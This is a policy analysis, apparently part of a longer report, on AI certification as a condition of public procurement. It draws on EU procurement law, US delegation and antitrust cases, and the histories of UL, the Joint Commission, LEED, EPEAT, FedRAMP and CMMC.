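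In 2012, in case C-368/10, the EU's Court of Justice held that a public buyer may consider organic farming and fair trade, and may award points for them. But it ruled that the province running the tender should have set out the criteria behind the EKO label instead of demanding the label itself. The province should also have let bidders earn the points by proving in other ways that their ingredients met the labels' criteria. It told bidders during the tender that it would accept equivalents, but that came too late to change the published terms.

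The EU then relaxed the rule. Under Article 43 of Directive 2014/24/EU, a public buyer may require a specific label if:

- the label's criteria all concern the thing it is buying
- the criteria are objectively verifiable and don't discriminate
- the label came out of an open and transparent process in which all relevant groups could take part
- anyone interested can get the label
- the applicant has no decisive influence over the body that sets the criteria.

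A buyer that requires a particular label must accept other labels with equivalent requirements. If a bidder could not get any suitable label in time, through no fault of its own, the buyer must consider other proof, such as a technical file from the manufacturer. If some of a label's criteria are unrelated to the purchase, the buyer can't require the label but can copy the relevant criteria into the tender.

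Article 44 applies similar rules to test reports and certificates from conformity assessment bodies. A buyer may ask for a certificate from one named body but must also accept certificates from equivalent bodies.

If a Dutch housing agency ran the same tender, it could name Alder Safe only if the label met all five conditions, and it would have to delete "No other evidence will be accepted". The label might well fail the open-process condition, because Alder wrote the standard alone. Dubai's AI Seal would fail more clearly, since it ranks companies by their contribution to Dubai's economy. ISO/IEC 42001 is a less obvious case, because the directive's introduction warns buyers against imposing conditions about a bidder's general corporate policy. The agency would need to connect the bidder's management system to the chatbot it is buying.

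The EU has been preparing to replace these rules. The Commission published an evaluation of the 2014 directives in October 2025 and included a new procurement law in its plans for 2026. The current directive took more than two years to get from proposal to adoption, and member states then had another two years to apply it, so buyers will probably be working with Articles 43 and 44 for some time.

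### How Britain handled timber

British timber buying shows how a government can accept several certificates without asking every purchasing officer to compare them. The government wrote its own criteria for legal and sustainable timber and paid a small expert body, the Central Point of Expertise on Timber, to assess certification schemes against them. The body's first review, in 2004, covered five schemes. Only two, the international Forest Stewardship Council and a Canadian scheme, met the sustainability criteria. Two others, PEFC and the American Sustainable Forestry Initiative, changed their rules and passed in 2005.

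A purchasing officer could then accept any approved certificate without knowing much about forests. Suppliers without one could offer other evidence, such as documents tracing the wood back to the forest, but this evidence took more work to check.

This gave the schemes a reason to improve, because each could lose government customers to the others. But a scheme that far exceeded the criteria earned no more credit than one that just met them. Environmental groups complained for years that PEFC was weaker than the Forest Stewardship Council. A government that did the same for AI would have to raise its criteria regularly, or developers would choose whichever approved certifier was easiest to satisfy.

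It would also need people who can judge AI certifiers. CAISI would be the obvious choice in the United States if it had the staff and permission to publish.

### Giving government power to a private body

The US Constitution limits how far the government can hand its powers to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set working hours and wages that would bind their competitors. Four years later, the Court allowed private coal boards to propose minimum prices, because a government commission made the final decision.

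The Court applied the same distinction in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the companies' contributions. A six-to-three majority upheld the arrangement, finding that the non-profit advises and does calculations while the FCC remains in charge.

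A challenge to the housing agency's tender on these grounds would probably fail, because the agency chose the condition itself and no developer has to bid. A challenge would be more likely to succeed if a regulation made Alder's certificate compulsory for all federal purchases and let Alder rewrite its standard whenever it liked. Alder could then shut a company out of the whole federal market without any official reviewing the reasons. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would avoid this problem by leaving licences and emergency orders to officials.

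An agency can reduce the risk with little effort by naming a fixed version of the standard and approving updates itself. This matters for a standard like AIUC-1, which changes every quarter. The contracting officer should also keep the power to accept a model without the certificate or reject one that has it.

### When rivals control the standard

Antitrust law limits what competitors may do through a certifier or scheme owner. The Supreme Court's leading case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), concerned a device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. Hydrolevel had begun to win customers from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive, who was vice-chairman of the society's boiler committee, helped draft a letter asking whether a device like Hydrolevel's complied with the society's safety code. The committee's chairman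 replied in a way that suggested it didn't, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

The Court held the society itself liable, even though it was a non-profit and its leaders had not approved the scheme. It reasoned that the society had given these volunteers the authority that made their letter so damaging, and that liability would encourage the society to supervise them.

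In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had tried to keep plastic pipes out of the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that they were in effect lobbying governments, which antitrust law normally permits. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the companies had packed a private association whose members had economic reasons to restrain competition.

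Suppose three large developers sit on Alder's board and vote for a rule that only their own models can meet. If a smaller developer loses government contracts as a result, it could sue the three companies and perhaps Alder too, and a successful antitrust claim normally brings three times the actual damages. The government's reliance on the certificate would not protect them and would probably increase the damages. The developers could still argue openly to the agency for a strict rule. They can also help write a standard, since they know the technology, as long as the process is fair and their competitors don't have to accept their verdict.

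### The tender redrafted

The housing agency can keep most of what it wanted from Alder:

| First draft | Redraft |
|---|---|
| The model must hold an Alder Safe certificate | An independent assessor must have tested the offered version of the model, with the tools and filters it will use, against the failure rates in the annex |
| The bidder needs it when bids are due | The bidder must provide the results before tenants first use the chatbot |
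| No other evidence will be accepted | An Alder Safe certificate under version 3 of the standard counts as proof, and so does equivalent evidence from another competent assessor |
| No alternative for late applicants | If a bidder could not get tested in time through no fault of its own, the agency will consider a technical file and run its own tests |
| Alder's decision is final | The contracting officer decides, gives written reasons, and may test any model again |
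| No rule on who controls the assessor | Neither the bidder nor its competitors may control the assessor or its standard |

The agency would also have to keep on file a written justification and an estimate of the testing costs, and announce the requirement early enough for developers to respond. If it wants the test results before it awards the contract, it should explain why.

The redraft may not lose Alder many customers. The Forest Service's tender for control panels used the legally preferred approach of allowing an "approved equal" to UL. According to the GAO ruling, 11 of the 12 bids still indicated UL certification.

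## How did certifiers of appliances, hospitals, buildings and computers win buyers' mandates?

When the Forest Service bought its control panels, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had been testing electrical goods for almost ninety years. Insurance companies were its first backers, and government support came later. Private schemes also certify hospitals, green buildings and computers, and their approval became, at least for a time, a normal condition of doing business with the US government. The schemes for buildings and computers have lost much of that status since January 2025.

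### Underwriters Laboratories

The 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago was full of untested electrical installations. Fire insurers brought in William Henry Merrill, a young engineer who had inspected wiring for insurers in Boston. The fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Merrill then opened a laboratory in the city with $350 of equipment and, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*, signed his first test report on March 24, 1894.

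Local insurers' associations paid for the work. They bore the cost of electrical fires no matter who had made the wiring, so they valued honest tests even if no manufacturer wanted them. Merrill and two assistants completed 75 tests in the first year, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, and in 1898 they published their first list of approved fittings and devices. In 1901 the laboratory got a charter and a bigger sponsor, the National Board of Fire Underwriters.

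Meanwhile the country had more than five competing sets of electrical rules. According to PASS National, several national organisations met in 1896 to write a common set and sent the draft to over 1,200 people in the United States and Europe. This became the National Electrical Code of 1897, which the National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted in place of its own rules. The same insurers therefore backed both the code and the laboratory.

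Cities and states later adopted the code as law, which gave UL more influence over sales than insurers alone could have given it. City inspectors had to decide whether the equipment in new buildings was safe. They usually had no laboratory to test it in, so they accepted a UL label as proof. The code left the decision to them and didn't require anyone to use UL, but a manufacturer that wanted to sell nationwide could hardly make its case to inspectors in every city, so it paid for the label.

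Federal recognition came much later, after Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970 to regulate workplaces. OSHA required much of the electrical equipment that employers used to be approved by a nationally recognised laboratory, and its rules named UL and Factory Mutual. MET, a smaller laboratory in Maryland, challenged this in court. In 1988 OSHA set up a procedure by which any laboratory could apply for recognition if it was competent and independent of the companies whose products it tested. OSHA recognised MET the following year, and UL and Factory Mutual eventually had to apply too.

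OSHA now recognizes about twenty laboratories, but many of them test against standards that UL wrote, so a rival that takes testing business from UL may still have to use UL's definition of a safe product. UL Research Institutes counts more than 1,700 UL standards since the first, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903.

OSHA's procedure came ninety years after UL's first list. GAO had been telling agencies since 1954 not to insist on a single laboratory's label, but its rulings on individual tenders apparently did little to weaken UL's position. That changed when OSHA, which many employers had to obey, started recognising other laboratories.

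### The Joint Commission

Hospital inspection began with surgeons. In 1917 the American College of Surgeons wrote a one-page minimum standard for hospitals, and it soon began inspecting them at its members' expense. Only 89 of the first 692 large hospitals it inspected met the standard. The College burned the list of results in 1919, before newspapers could get it.

By 1951 the programme had grown too expensive for the surgeons. They joined with associations of physicians and hospitals to create what is now the Joint Commission, which started charging hospitals for inspections in 1964.

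A year later, Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Medicare pays hospitals for patients' care, so officials had to decide which hospitals were fit to be paid. They had eleven months, from the President's signature to the first day of coverage, to consider several thousand hospitals.

Congress let accreditation by the Joint Commission satisfy most of Medicare's requirements for hospitals. Under the former statute, which J. J. Keller's *Effect of accreditation* reproduces, an accredited hospital "shall be deemed to meet" them. The exceptions included a rule on reviewing whether patients needed their treatment. Officials could see the Commission's inspection report on a hospital on request. The original law also barred them from setting health and safety requirements higher than the Commission's, so a private body in effect set the limit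 on what the government could require.

The Commission's accreditation was never strictly compulsory, since a hospital could ask for a state inspection instead. But Health Inequality Lab's *Joint Commission Memo* explains that the Commission's power was automatic, whereas a competing accreditor needed the health secretary's approval and could lose it. By 2008 the Commission accredited 88 percent of US hospitals, according to *Joint Commission Must Reapply for Hospital Deeming Authority* by AORN, an association of operating-room nurses.

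Congress began to rein in the Commission in 1972, when it let officials set higher requirements and told them to check a sample of accredited hospitals. In 2004 GAO looked at 500 accredited hospitals that state agencies had reinspected. The state inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the Commission had missed the problems at 123 of those, or about a quarter of all 500. Some of the problems may have arisen between the two inspections, and many concerned fire safety rather than medical treatment. Even so, it was a poor result for an inspector whose approval was supposed to replace a government inspection.

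GAO also pointed out that Medicare officials had little power to make the Commission improve. MDedge's *Joint Commission Now Under CMS Oversight* says the Commission's authority "had been automatic" and was not overseen by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare.

Congress changed this on July 15, 2008, when it overrode President Bush's veto of an act that was mostly about doctors' pay. The act required the Joint Commission to apply to CMS like any other accreditor and show that its requirements were at least as stringent as Medicare's. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS approves Joint Commission's hospital deeming authority* links the change to years of criticism of the Commission's ability to detect serious deficiencies.

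Accredited hospitals kept their status during a transition period, and CMS approved the Commission's first application for a term running to 2014. Accreditors must reapply at least every six years, and the Commission's most recent term ended in July 2025 (CMS, 2025). CMS also approved a new competitor, DNV, in September 2008. The Commission still accredits most US hospitals, so the loss of its privilege increased oversight much more than competition.

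### LEED and Green Globes

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) rates buildings by awarding points for features such as low energy use, efficient plumbing and recycled materials. A property developer, an environmental lawyer and an air-conditioning executive founded its owner, the non-profit US Green Building Council, in 1993. Members' dues and an Energy Department grant helped pay for the early work. The Council tried out LEED in 1998 and released the first full public version in 2000.

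Public agencies that construct buildings were among LEED's first customers. Seattle adopted LEED for its larger city buildings in 2000. GSA, which constructs and manages buildings for other federal agencies, began requiring certification in 2003. According to GSA's *Getting to Know the P100* (2024), the agency raised its requirement in 2010 to LEED Gold, the second-highest level, for new buildings and the largest renovations.

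The timber industry objected that LEED gave credit for certified wood only if the certificate came from the Forest Stewardship Council, when many American forests had certificates from the rival Sustainable Forestry Initiative. The credit was worth just one of 110 possible points in the 2009 version, where a building needed 50 for Silver, so an architect could easily do without it. But public buildings were an important market and a form of publicity, and owners of forests with other certificates didn't want governments treating their wood as inferior.

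The Green Building Initiative, a non-profit, brought a competitor, Green Globes, from Canada to the United States in 2004. A former timber executive led the non-profit, and timber and other building-materials companies helped to finance it.

#### The federal review

The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 gave LEED's competitors a regular opportunity to challenge it by requiring GSA to review green building systems every five years and make a recommendation to the Energy Secretary. The Secretary then identifies the systems for use across the government, according to GSA's *Green Building Certification System Review*, which also lists the completed studies.

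GSA had an independent laboratory screen more than 180 green building systems, tools and standards for the review it published in 2012. FMLink's *GSA releases initial report evaluating green building certification systems* reports that the screening kept those that assessed whole buildings, were available in the United States and used third-party certification. Only LEED, Green Globes and the Living Building Challenge passed. The final recommendation came in October 2013, after 17 months of study and much debate, according to Architect Magazine's *GSA Chooses LEED and Green Globes*.

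GSA (2013) told the Energy Secretary that agencies should keep using private certifiers, because this saved the cost of building a duplicate federal system while "drawing on the expertise of the private sector". It recommended that agencies choose between LEED and Green Globes; previously, only LEED had been recommended. For new buildings and major renovations, it said agencies should aim for at least LEED Silver or two Green Globes.

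Under a points system, a building can earn its points in the wrong categories, so GSA's letter also advised agencies to earn as many as possible for energy and water and to concentrate on the credits that matched federal law. GSA also wanted the government to help develop the rating systems and to review each new version within a year of its release.

In 2014 the Energy Department set conditions for certifiers of federal buildings (eCFR, *Green Building Certification for Federal Buildings*, 2014). They apply only if an agency chooses to certify a building and the project costs at least $2.5 million in 2007 dollars. The certifier's system must be open to public comment and revised by consensus, and independent assessors must be able to verify its criteria. It must also include a check, at least every four years after people move in, that the building is still saving energy and water. AI buyers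 could require similar checks, but much more often.

Later reviews admitted more systems. In the next round, GSA reviewed more than 100 green building systems and selected five (Green Building Law Update, 2019). GSA (2024) recommended six systems for existing buildings but still offered only Green Globes and LEED for new ones.

In 2013 GSA told other federal agencies that they could use either LEED or Green Globes, but Green Globes gained less from this than its backers might have hoped. GSA also advised each agency to settle on one system to make the best use of its training, and in October 2024 GSA still required LEED Gold for its own new buildings.

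#### The states' measures

Opponents had more success in some states. In December 2011 Maine's governor, Paul LePage, ordered that green standards for state buildings give equal credit to wood from several certification schemes, which LEED didn't do. Georgia's governor signed a similar order in 2012, and other southern states followed. The chemical and plastics industries joined the campaign when drafts of the next LEED version offered credit for avoiding certain substances. In 2014 Ohio's Senate passed a resolution urging state agencies not to use that version.

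The Green Building Council delayed the new version, and in 2016 it began a trial that let projects earn the wood credit with timber from other schemes. It's hard to say whether this improved LEED. The opposition came largely from companies whose products earned too few points, so it wasn't a disinterested check on quality. Still, a private body was deciding which wood had the advantage in public buildings, so elected officials had reason to ask how it decided.

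### EPEAT and Apple

EPEAT, the Electronic Product Environmental Assessment Tool, is a register of computers and other electronics that meet environmental criteria. It was created to help purchasing offices that wanted greener computers but, in the early 2000s, had no common standard to put in their tenders. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for negotiations among manufacturers, buyers, recyclers and environmental groups. The resulting standard appeared in 2006, and the Green Electronics Council, a small non-profit in Oregon, opened the register that July.

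EPEAT's first standard for computers had 23 required criteria and 28 optional ones. A product earned Bronze if it met all the required criteria, Silver if it also met half of the optional ones, and Gold if it met three-quarters of them. Manufacturers paid an annual fee and declared for themselves that their products qualified. The Council checked a sample afterwards, so EPEAT in those years was closer to audited self-declaration than to certification.

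EPEAT won its federal mandate only six months after its register opened. In January 2007, President Bush ordered agencies to ensure that at least 95 percent of the electronics they bought were EPEAT-registered, wherever EPEAT covered that type of product. The requirement then went into the federal purchasing regulations, and Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023) still included it.

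Apple tested EPEAT's strength in late June 2012 by asking it to remove all 39 of Apple's registered products. Apple had just released a thin laptop with the battery glued to the case, which made the machine hard to take apart for recycling. According to EPEAT's chief executive, Apple said its design direction no longer fitted EPEAT's requirements.

News of Apple's withdrawal from the register came out on July 6. A few days later, San Francisco officials said the city would tell its departments that Apple's desktops and laptops no longer qualified for purchase with city funds. On July 13, Apple's head of hardware engineering, Bob Mansfield, called the withdrawal "a mistake" in an open letter and announced that all eligible Apple products were back on the register.

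San Francisco's money can't have been the reason Apple returned to EPEAT. The city had reportedly spent about $45,000 on Apple products in 2010, and in 2012 Apple took in that much every nine or ten seconds. Federal agencies and many universities also used EPEAT, so Apple had far more to lose if they followed the city's example. Mansfield attributed the return to complaints from loyal customers. Apple returned before any of these buyers could take much business elsewhere, so the episode is better evidence of the power of embarrassment than of lost sales. But the purchasing rules probably contributed to the embarrassment, because they let a city publicly enforce an obscure register.

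Apple may also have got some of what it wanted. In October 2012, after reviewing several very thin laptops, including Apple's, EPEAT decided that they all met the standard. It generously interpreted the criterion on whether owners could take them apart with commonly available tools, and repair advocates complained that the criterion no longer meant much. There is no proof that Apple's brief departure influenced the decision, but a register that depends on a few large manufacturers has a reason to keep them.

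### LEED and EPEAT after the purchasing rewrite

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the 2021 executive order on federal sustainability. In February, the Civilian Agency Acquisition Council's *CAAC Letter 2025-02* (2025) allowed civilian agencies to depart from the purchasing rules based on that order.

The same month, GSA's chief architect withdrew the agency's building standards, which had contained the LEED Gold requirement (Hardy, 2025, *Rescission of PBS P100 Facilities Standards*). The withdrawal applied even to projects under construction, unless they were at least half complete by value. GSA's *Revised PBS Interim Core Building Standards Training* (2025) lists LEED certification as "out", though a tenant agency can still have it by asking and paying for it. GSA also stopped enforcing its sustainability requirements in existing leases (*Removing Sustainable Requirements from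 Lease Acquisitions*, 2025).

The Army also dropped its LEED requirement in December 2025. It had used LEED Silver to show that its buildings met a legal duty to apply sustainable design principles. That duty still applies, but the Army now certifies its own compliance. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *LEED requirement revocation and Army Self Certification* (2026), projects must now use a set of federal checklists, and the Army is developing its own process for verifying the results.

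GSA and the Army no longer require LEED, but agencies may still choose it. The Energy Department's conditions for certifiers remained in the regulations in July 2026, and the 2007 act still requires GSA to review the rating systems every five years.

A 2024 rule told agencies to buy sustainable products and services as far as practicable, and it counted EPEAT products as sustainable because EPA recommended the label. Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Moves Forward with Rollback of Sustainable Procurement Language in FAR* explains that the 2025 rewrite defines a "sustainable product" as one that meets a purchasing programme required by statute. Energy Star, the government's label for energy efficiency, still qualifies because a statute supports it, but EPEAT dropped out because it was on a list that EPA had drawn up without such a statute.

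GSA's version of the new text took effect on November 3, 2025, under Koses's memo *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 23* (2025). *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* reports that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the rewrite's interim texts. Yet EPA's web page *2024 Revisions to the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, last updated in March 2026, still says that federal purchasers must buy EPEAT-registered electronics. This correctly describes the 2024 rule, which formally remains in place until a new regulation replaces it, but most agencies now work from the interim text. The September 2026 batch of proposed regulations didn't include the part on sustainable products. In practice, a contracting officer may choose EPEAT computers but usually doesn't have to.

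Beveridge & Diamond points out that manufacturers who redesigned their products to qualify may now compete for federal sales with companies that did not. A developer who pays for an AI certificate because an executive order favours it could face the same problem. But executive mandates can last. The EPEAT requirement lasted 18 years, through several presidencies, including Trump's first.

### How the four paths compare

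| Scheme | Who supported it early | First major public reliance | What limited its power | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL | Fire insurers, from the 1890s | City inspectors enforcing the electrical code | OSHA's recognition of competing laboratories, 1988 | One of about twenty recognised laboratories, and still an important writer of standards |
| Joint Commission | Surgeons from 1917, then hospitals | Medicare, 1965 | Federal checks from 1972; loss of automatic status, 2008 | Dominant, but must reapply to CMS |
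| LEED | Members and the Energy Department | Seattle, 2000; GSA, 2003 | State orders from 2011; Green Globes, 2013; withdrawal of mandates, 2025 | Optional for federal agencies |
| EPEAT | EPA and manufacturers | Presidential order, 2007 | Dependence on large manufacturers; the 2025 rewrite | Usually optional for federal buyers |

All four had supporters before a government required anything. UL and the Joint Commission had the most useful supporters, who wanted the inspections for their own reasons. Fire insurers would have paid Merrill even if no city had adopted an electrical code, and surgeons wanted decent hospitals to operate in. LEED had paying members, but many of them were architects and manufacturers who hoped demand for green buildings would grow. EPEAT depended on EPA from the beginning, so it was partly a government project, though privately run.

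The public bodies that came to rely on certifiers were usually short of expertise or time. City inspectors had no laboratories, and Medicare officials had less than a year. GSA said that private certifiers saved it from having to build its own system. Each certifier already had a finished list or method that officials could adopt at once. The Open Source Initiative's list of approved licences entered government policy in the same way.

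Rival certifiers usually won a place in buyers' mandates later, and only after someone with a grievance pushed for it. MET sued OSHA, and the timber industry financed Green Globes. The Joint Commission is a partial exception, because evidence of missed deficiencies seems to have mattered more than competitors' complaints. EPEAT never had to share its federal mandate with a rival register, although several testing companies, including UL, now check manufacturers' claims for it.

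Following these steps wouldn't guarantee an AI certifier a mandate. These four certifiers are among the most successful in the United States, and plenty of others probably had a supporter and a finished standard but still failed. GSA's 2012 review started with more than 180 green building systems, tools and standards and recommended two. Many of the rest were never meant to certify whole buildings, so this is only a rough guide to the odds, but most rating systems clearly don't win a federal mandate.

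The cases also don't show that a mandate proves a certifier's quality. The Joint Commission had held its special position for 39 years when GAO showed how much its inspections missed. GAO could show this only because Congress had passed a law in 1972 ordering someone else to inspect some of the same hospitals. That law is probably the most useful precedent for AI among these cases. An agency that relies on a private certificate could retest a random sample of certified systems and publish how often the certifier had missed something serious.

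### Where AI differs

Fire insurers knew what fires cost because they paid the claims. An insurer of AI, such as AIUC, has much less information about losses. Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where incident reporting is mandatory, and with medicines, which are monitored for side effects after they go on sale. They find no standardised, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures in the United States. Some state laws now require frontier developers to report the most serious incidents, but an insurer would also need to know about ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives tenants the wrong deadline.

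Developers also have reasons to keep quiet. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's limitations gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors material to use against it, while a rival that discloses little avoids that risk. This was less of a problem for Merrill's sponsors, because a burnt-out building is hard to hide.

AI also changes much faster. GSA gave itself up to a year to study each new version of a rating system, which was reasonable for buildings that would stand for decades, but a leading AI developer may release several models in that time. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. UL didn't have this problem with light switches, so it could assume that a switch identical to the one it tested would work the same way in a house.

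Only a handful of companies also make frontier AI models, so each has more leverage over a certifier than a single hospital had over the Joint Commission, which had thousands of others. Each is also in a stronger position than Apple was in 2012, when San Francisco could do without Macs because several other companies sold good office computers. If an agency's AI certificate required something that two of the three best developers refused to do, the agency would probably drop the certificate before it dropped the developers. A certifier might do better to begin with the chatbots and other systems that many smaller firms build on those models.

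Most agencies would find an AI certifier harder to replace than the Army found LEED. The Army could substitute its own checklists because LEED's criteria are public and the Army employs engineers who understand buildings. Most agencies have nobody who could do the same for a frontier model. If they dropped an outside certifier, they would have to rely on CAISI or another government tester, or on the developer's word.

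## What happened when cybersecurity assessments became conditions of US government sales?

The closest US precedents for AI certification are two schemes that made private security assessments a condition of selling to the government. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, opened in 2012, and Congress has since written it into law. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers defence contractors. It is separate from CMMI, the software process rating in Odisha's tender. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC's main third-party requirement, four months before it was due to take effect.

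### FedRAMP: one approval for many agencies

A company selling the same email service to twenty agencies might once have gone through twenty security reviews. In December 2011, OMB told agencies to share this work through FedRAMP, a common programme at GSA.

The provider first documents how it meets a set of security controls, which number more than 300 for a service of moderate sensitivity. It then hires an accredited private assessor, who tests the controls, tries to break in and writes a report. A private non-profit, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, checks that the assessors are competent. An official at one agency then reads the evidence and decides whether to accept the risk and approve the service. Other agencies can use the same evidence to make their own decisions.

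Suppose a full review costs $1 million and twenty agencies want the service. Separate reviews would cost $20 million. If one agency does the full review and the other nineteen spend $50,000 each reading the file, the total is $1.95 million. But each agency would rather let another do the full review. For years a provider needed either an agency willing to go first or one of the few places in a central board's queue, so new companies without a government customer had trouble getting approved.

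Agencies also did not always follow the policy. GAO reported in December 2019 that the 24 largest agencies had increased their FedRAMP authorisations (each is one agency's approval of one service) from 390 to 926 in two years. But 15 of the 24 were using a total of 247 services that had not gone through FedRAMP, and OMB was not monitoring whether agencies complied. By April 2023 the number of authorisations had risen by another 60 percent or so. Estimates of the cost of an authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions.

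In December 2022, the FedRAMP Authorization Act gave a statutory basis to FedRAMP authorisation, which Tillipman notes was already a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Agencies must now presume that an existing authorisation is adequate for reuse unless they can show a need for something more. The act as passed expires in December 2027 unless Congress renews it.

### The redesign called 20x

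In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, which aims to replace much of the written documentation with automated checks. Previously, a provider might write several pages on how it controls access to its servers, and an assessor would check a sample. Under 20x, software tests the settings repeatedly and reports the results, and the assessor mainly checks whether those tests work. Providers in the pilot didn't need an agency to sponsor them.

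GSA reported in the summer of 2025 that FedRAMP had completed 114 authorisations so far that fiscal year, more than twice the previous year's total, and that its review took about five weeks instead of more than a year. Most of these services had used the older route, so GSA's work on its own backlog probably explains more of the improvement than FedRAMP 20x does. The five weeks exclude the time a provider spends preparing for and going through the assessment.

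In August 2025, GSA gave AI chat services priority in FedRAMP 20x. If the housing agency's chatbot runs on an approved service, the agency has some assurance that outsiders can't easily read tenants' messages, but no evidence about whether the chatbot gives tenants the right deadline for appealing an eviction.

### Why the Pentagon stopped relying on self-declaration

About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, and many hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as drawings of an aircraft part. The Pentagon's contracts required these companies to meet 110 security requirements from a NIST standard, but it largely relied on the companies' own statements that they did. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not meeting the requirements consistently. Congress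 then ordered the Pentagon to develop a cybersecurity framework for contractors, and the Pentagon established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020.

The Pentagon scores companies' cybersecurity from −203 to 110, with 110 for meeting every requirement. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026) reports that government assessors gave LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, a score of −170. The company paid $507,144 in June 2026 to settle allegations that it had knowingly made false claims for payment while failing to meet its contracts' security requirements for almost four years.

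Honest companies can also overrate themselves. The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits CMMC's assessors, had to meet the same 110 requirements. The Cyber AB (2026) admits that its self-assessment was less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It attributes this partly to a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report a weakness to their managers may be reporting their own poor work. The Cyber AB has an interest in defending outside assessment, but this account is more convincing than most because it doesn't flatter the organisation.

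### A private accreditor and a narrower scheme

The Pentagon did not have enough staff to inspect its suppliers. In March 2020 it signed a memorandum with a new non-profit, now called The Cyber AB, and that November the two signed a contract under which the Pentagon pays nothing. The Cyber AB is the scheme's only accreditation body. It authorises the private firms that assess contractors, enforces their code of conduct and hears appeals that a firm and its client can't settle. The Pentagon's own assessors must also check that a firm's computers meet the 110 requirements before the firm can start work.

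The original plan had five levels and required almost every contractor to get an outside assessment. Companies objected to the complexity and the cost, and about three-quarters of them were small businesses. In November 2021 the Pentagon reduced the scheme to three levels:

| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
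| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or a private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

PubKGroup reported in 2021 that private assessors would certify only certain companies at Level 2. But Secureframe, citing the Pentagon's cost analysis, says 93 percent of companies with controlled information would need a private assessment. The 2021 changes therefore mostly helped companies that held no controlled information.

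The Pentagon took another four years to write the necessary regulations. CMMC began to enter contracts on November 10, 2025. In the first phase, the Pentagon mainly required self-assessments, though it already required private assessments in some tenders. From November 10, 2026, private assessment was to become the normal condition for new contracts involving controlled information.

### The suspension of July 2026

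On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon called off the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program, CMMC, and all later phases. Its memo cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Secureframe reports that contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside assessments from open tenders, and from existing contracts when they next extended or amended them. During the review, they could require only self-assessments.

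The 110 requirements still apply. The Department of War's official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), says the department will enforce them through self-assessments and a few government-led assessments. A contractor that lies about its score also risks a False Claims Act case. But LOGZONE allegedly went almost four years without meeting the requirements, so this risk may not deter companies that think a government assessor is unlikely to visit.

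A task force was supposed to report within 60 days. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the task force received over 1,100 industry responses, more than half of which supported the suspension. Companies that expected to pay for assessments had the most reason to respond, so the responses aren't a good measure of whether the scheme was worthwhile. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

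Some large contractors had gone further than the Pentagon. In April, L3Harris Missile Solutions asked suppliers on the relevant contracts for proof of certification by July 30 and warned that it would exclude those who didn't qualify. Secureframe points out that the Pentagon's memo doesn't order companies to drop requirements they set for their own reasons. Companies can therefore keep enforcing a condition after a government withdraws it.

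The assessors lost the most from the suspension, because they had trained staff and secured their own systems on the understanding that the Pentagon would send them customers. A Florida assessment firm has sued the Pentagon, alleging that it bypassed public rulemaking when it imposed the suspension (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). The Cyber AB warned in August that the network of assessors would not survive another long gap while officials rewrite the rules. Anyone who starts an AI certifier on the promise of a government mandate risks similar losses if the mandate is suspended.

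Civilian agencies may not provide another market for assessors. A regulation proposed in June 2026 would require nearly all federal contractors to protect controlled information, but Secureframe reports that contractors would declare their own compliance, with no outside assessment.

### Could the assessors have kept up?

The number of assessors and certificates grew quickly from a very low base:

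| Date | Authorised assessor firms | Individual certified assessors | Contractors with Level 2 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 | Not reported |
| March 2026 | 103 | Not reported | 1,074 |
| August 2026 | Over 110 | Over 1,100 | About 2,000 |

The December figures come from GAO, the March ones from Secureframe and the August ones from The Cyber AB.

PreVeil, which sells compliance software, estimates that about 80,000 companies would need an assessment. Because a certificate lasts three years, assessors would have to complete about 2,200 assessments a month to keep all of them certified. With 110 firms, that is about one assessment per firm every working day. Between March and August 2026, assessors completed about 200 a month.

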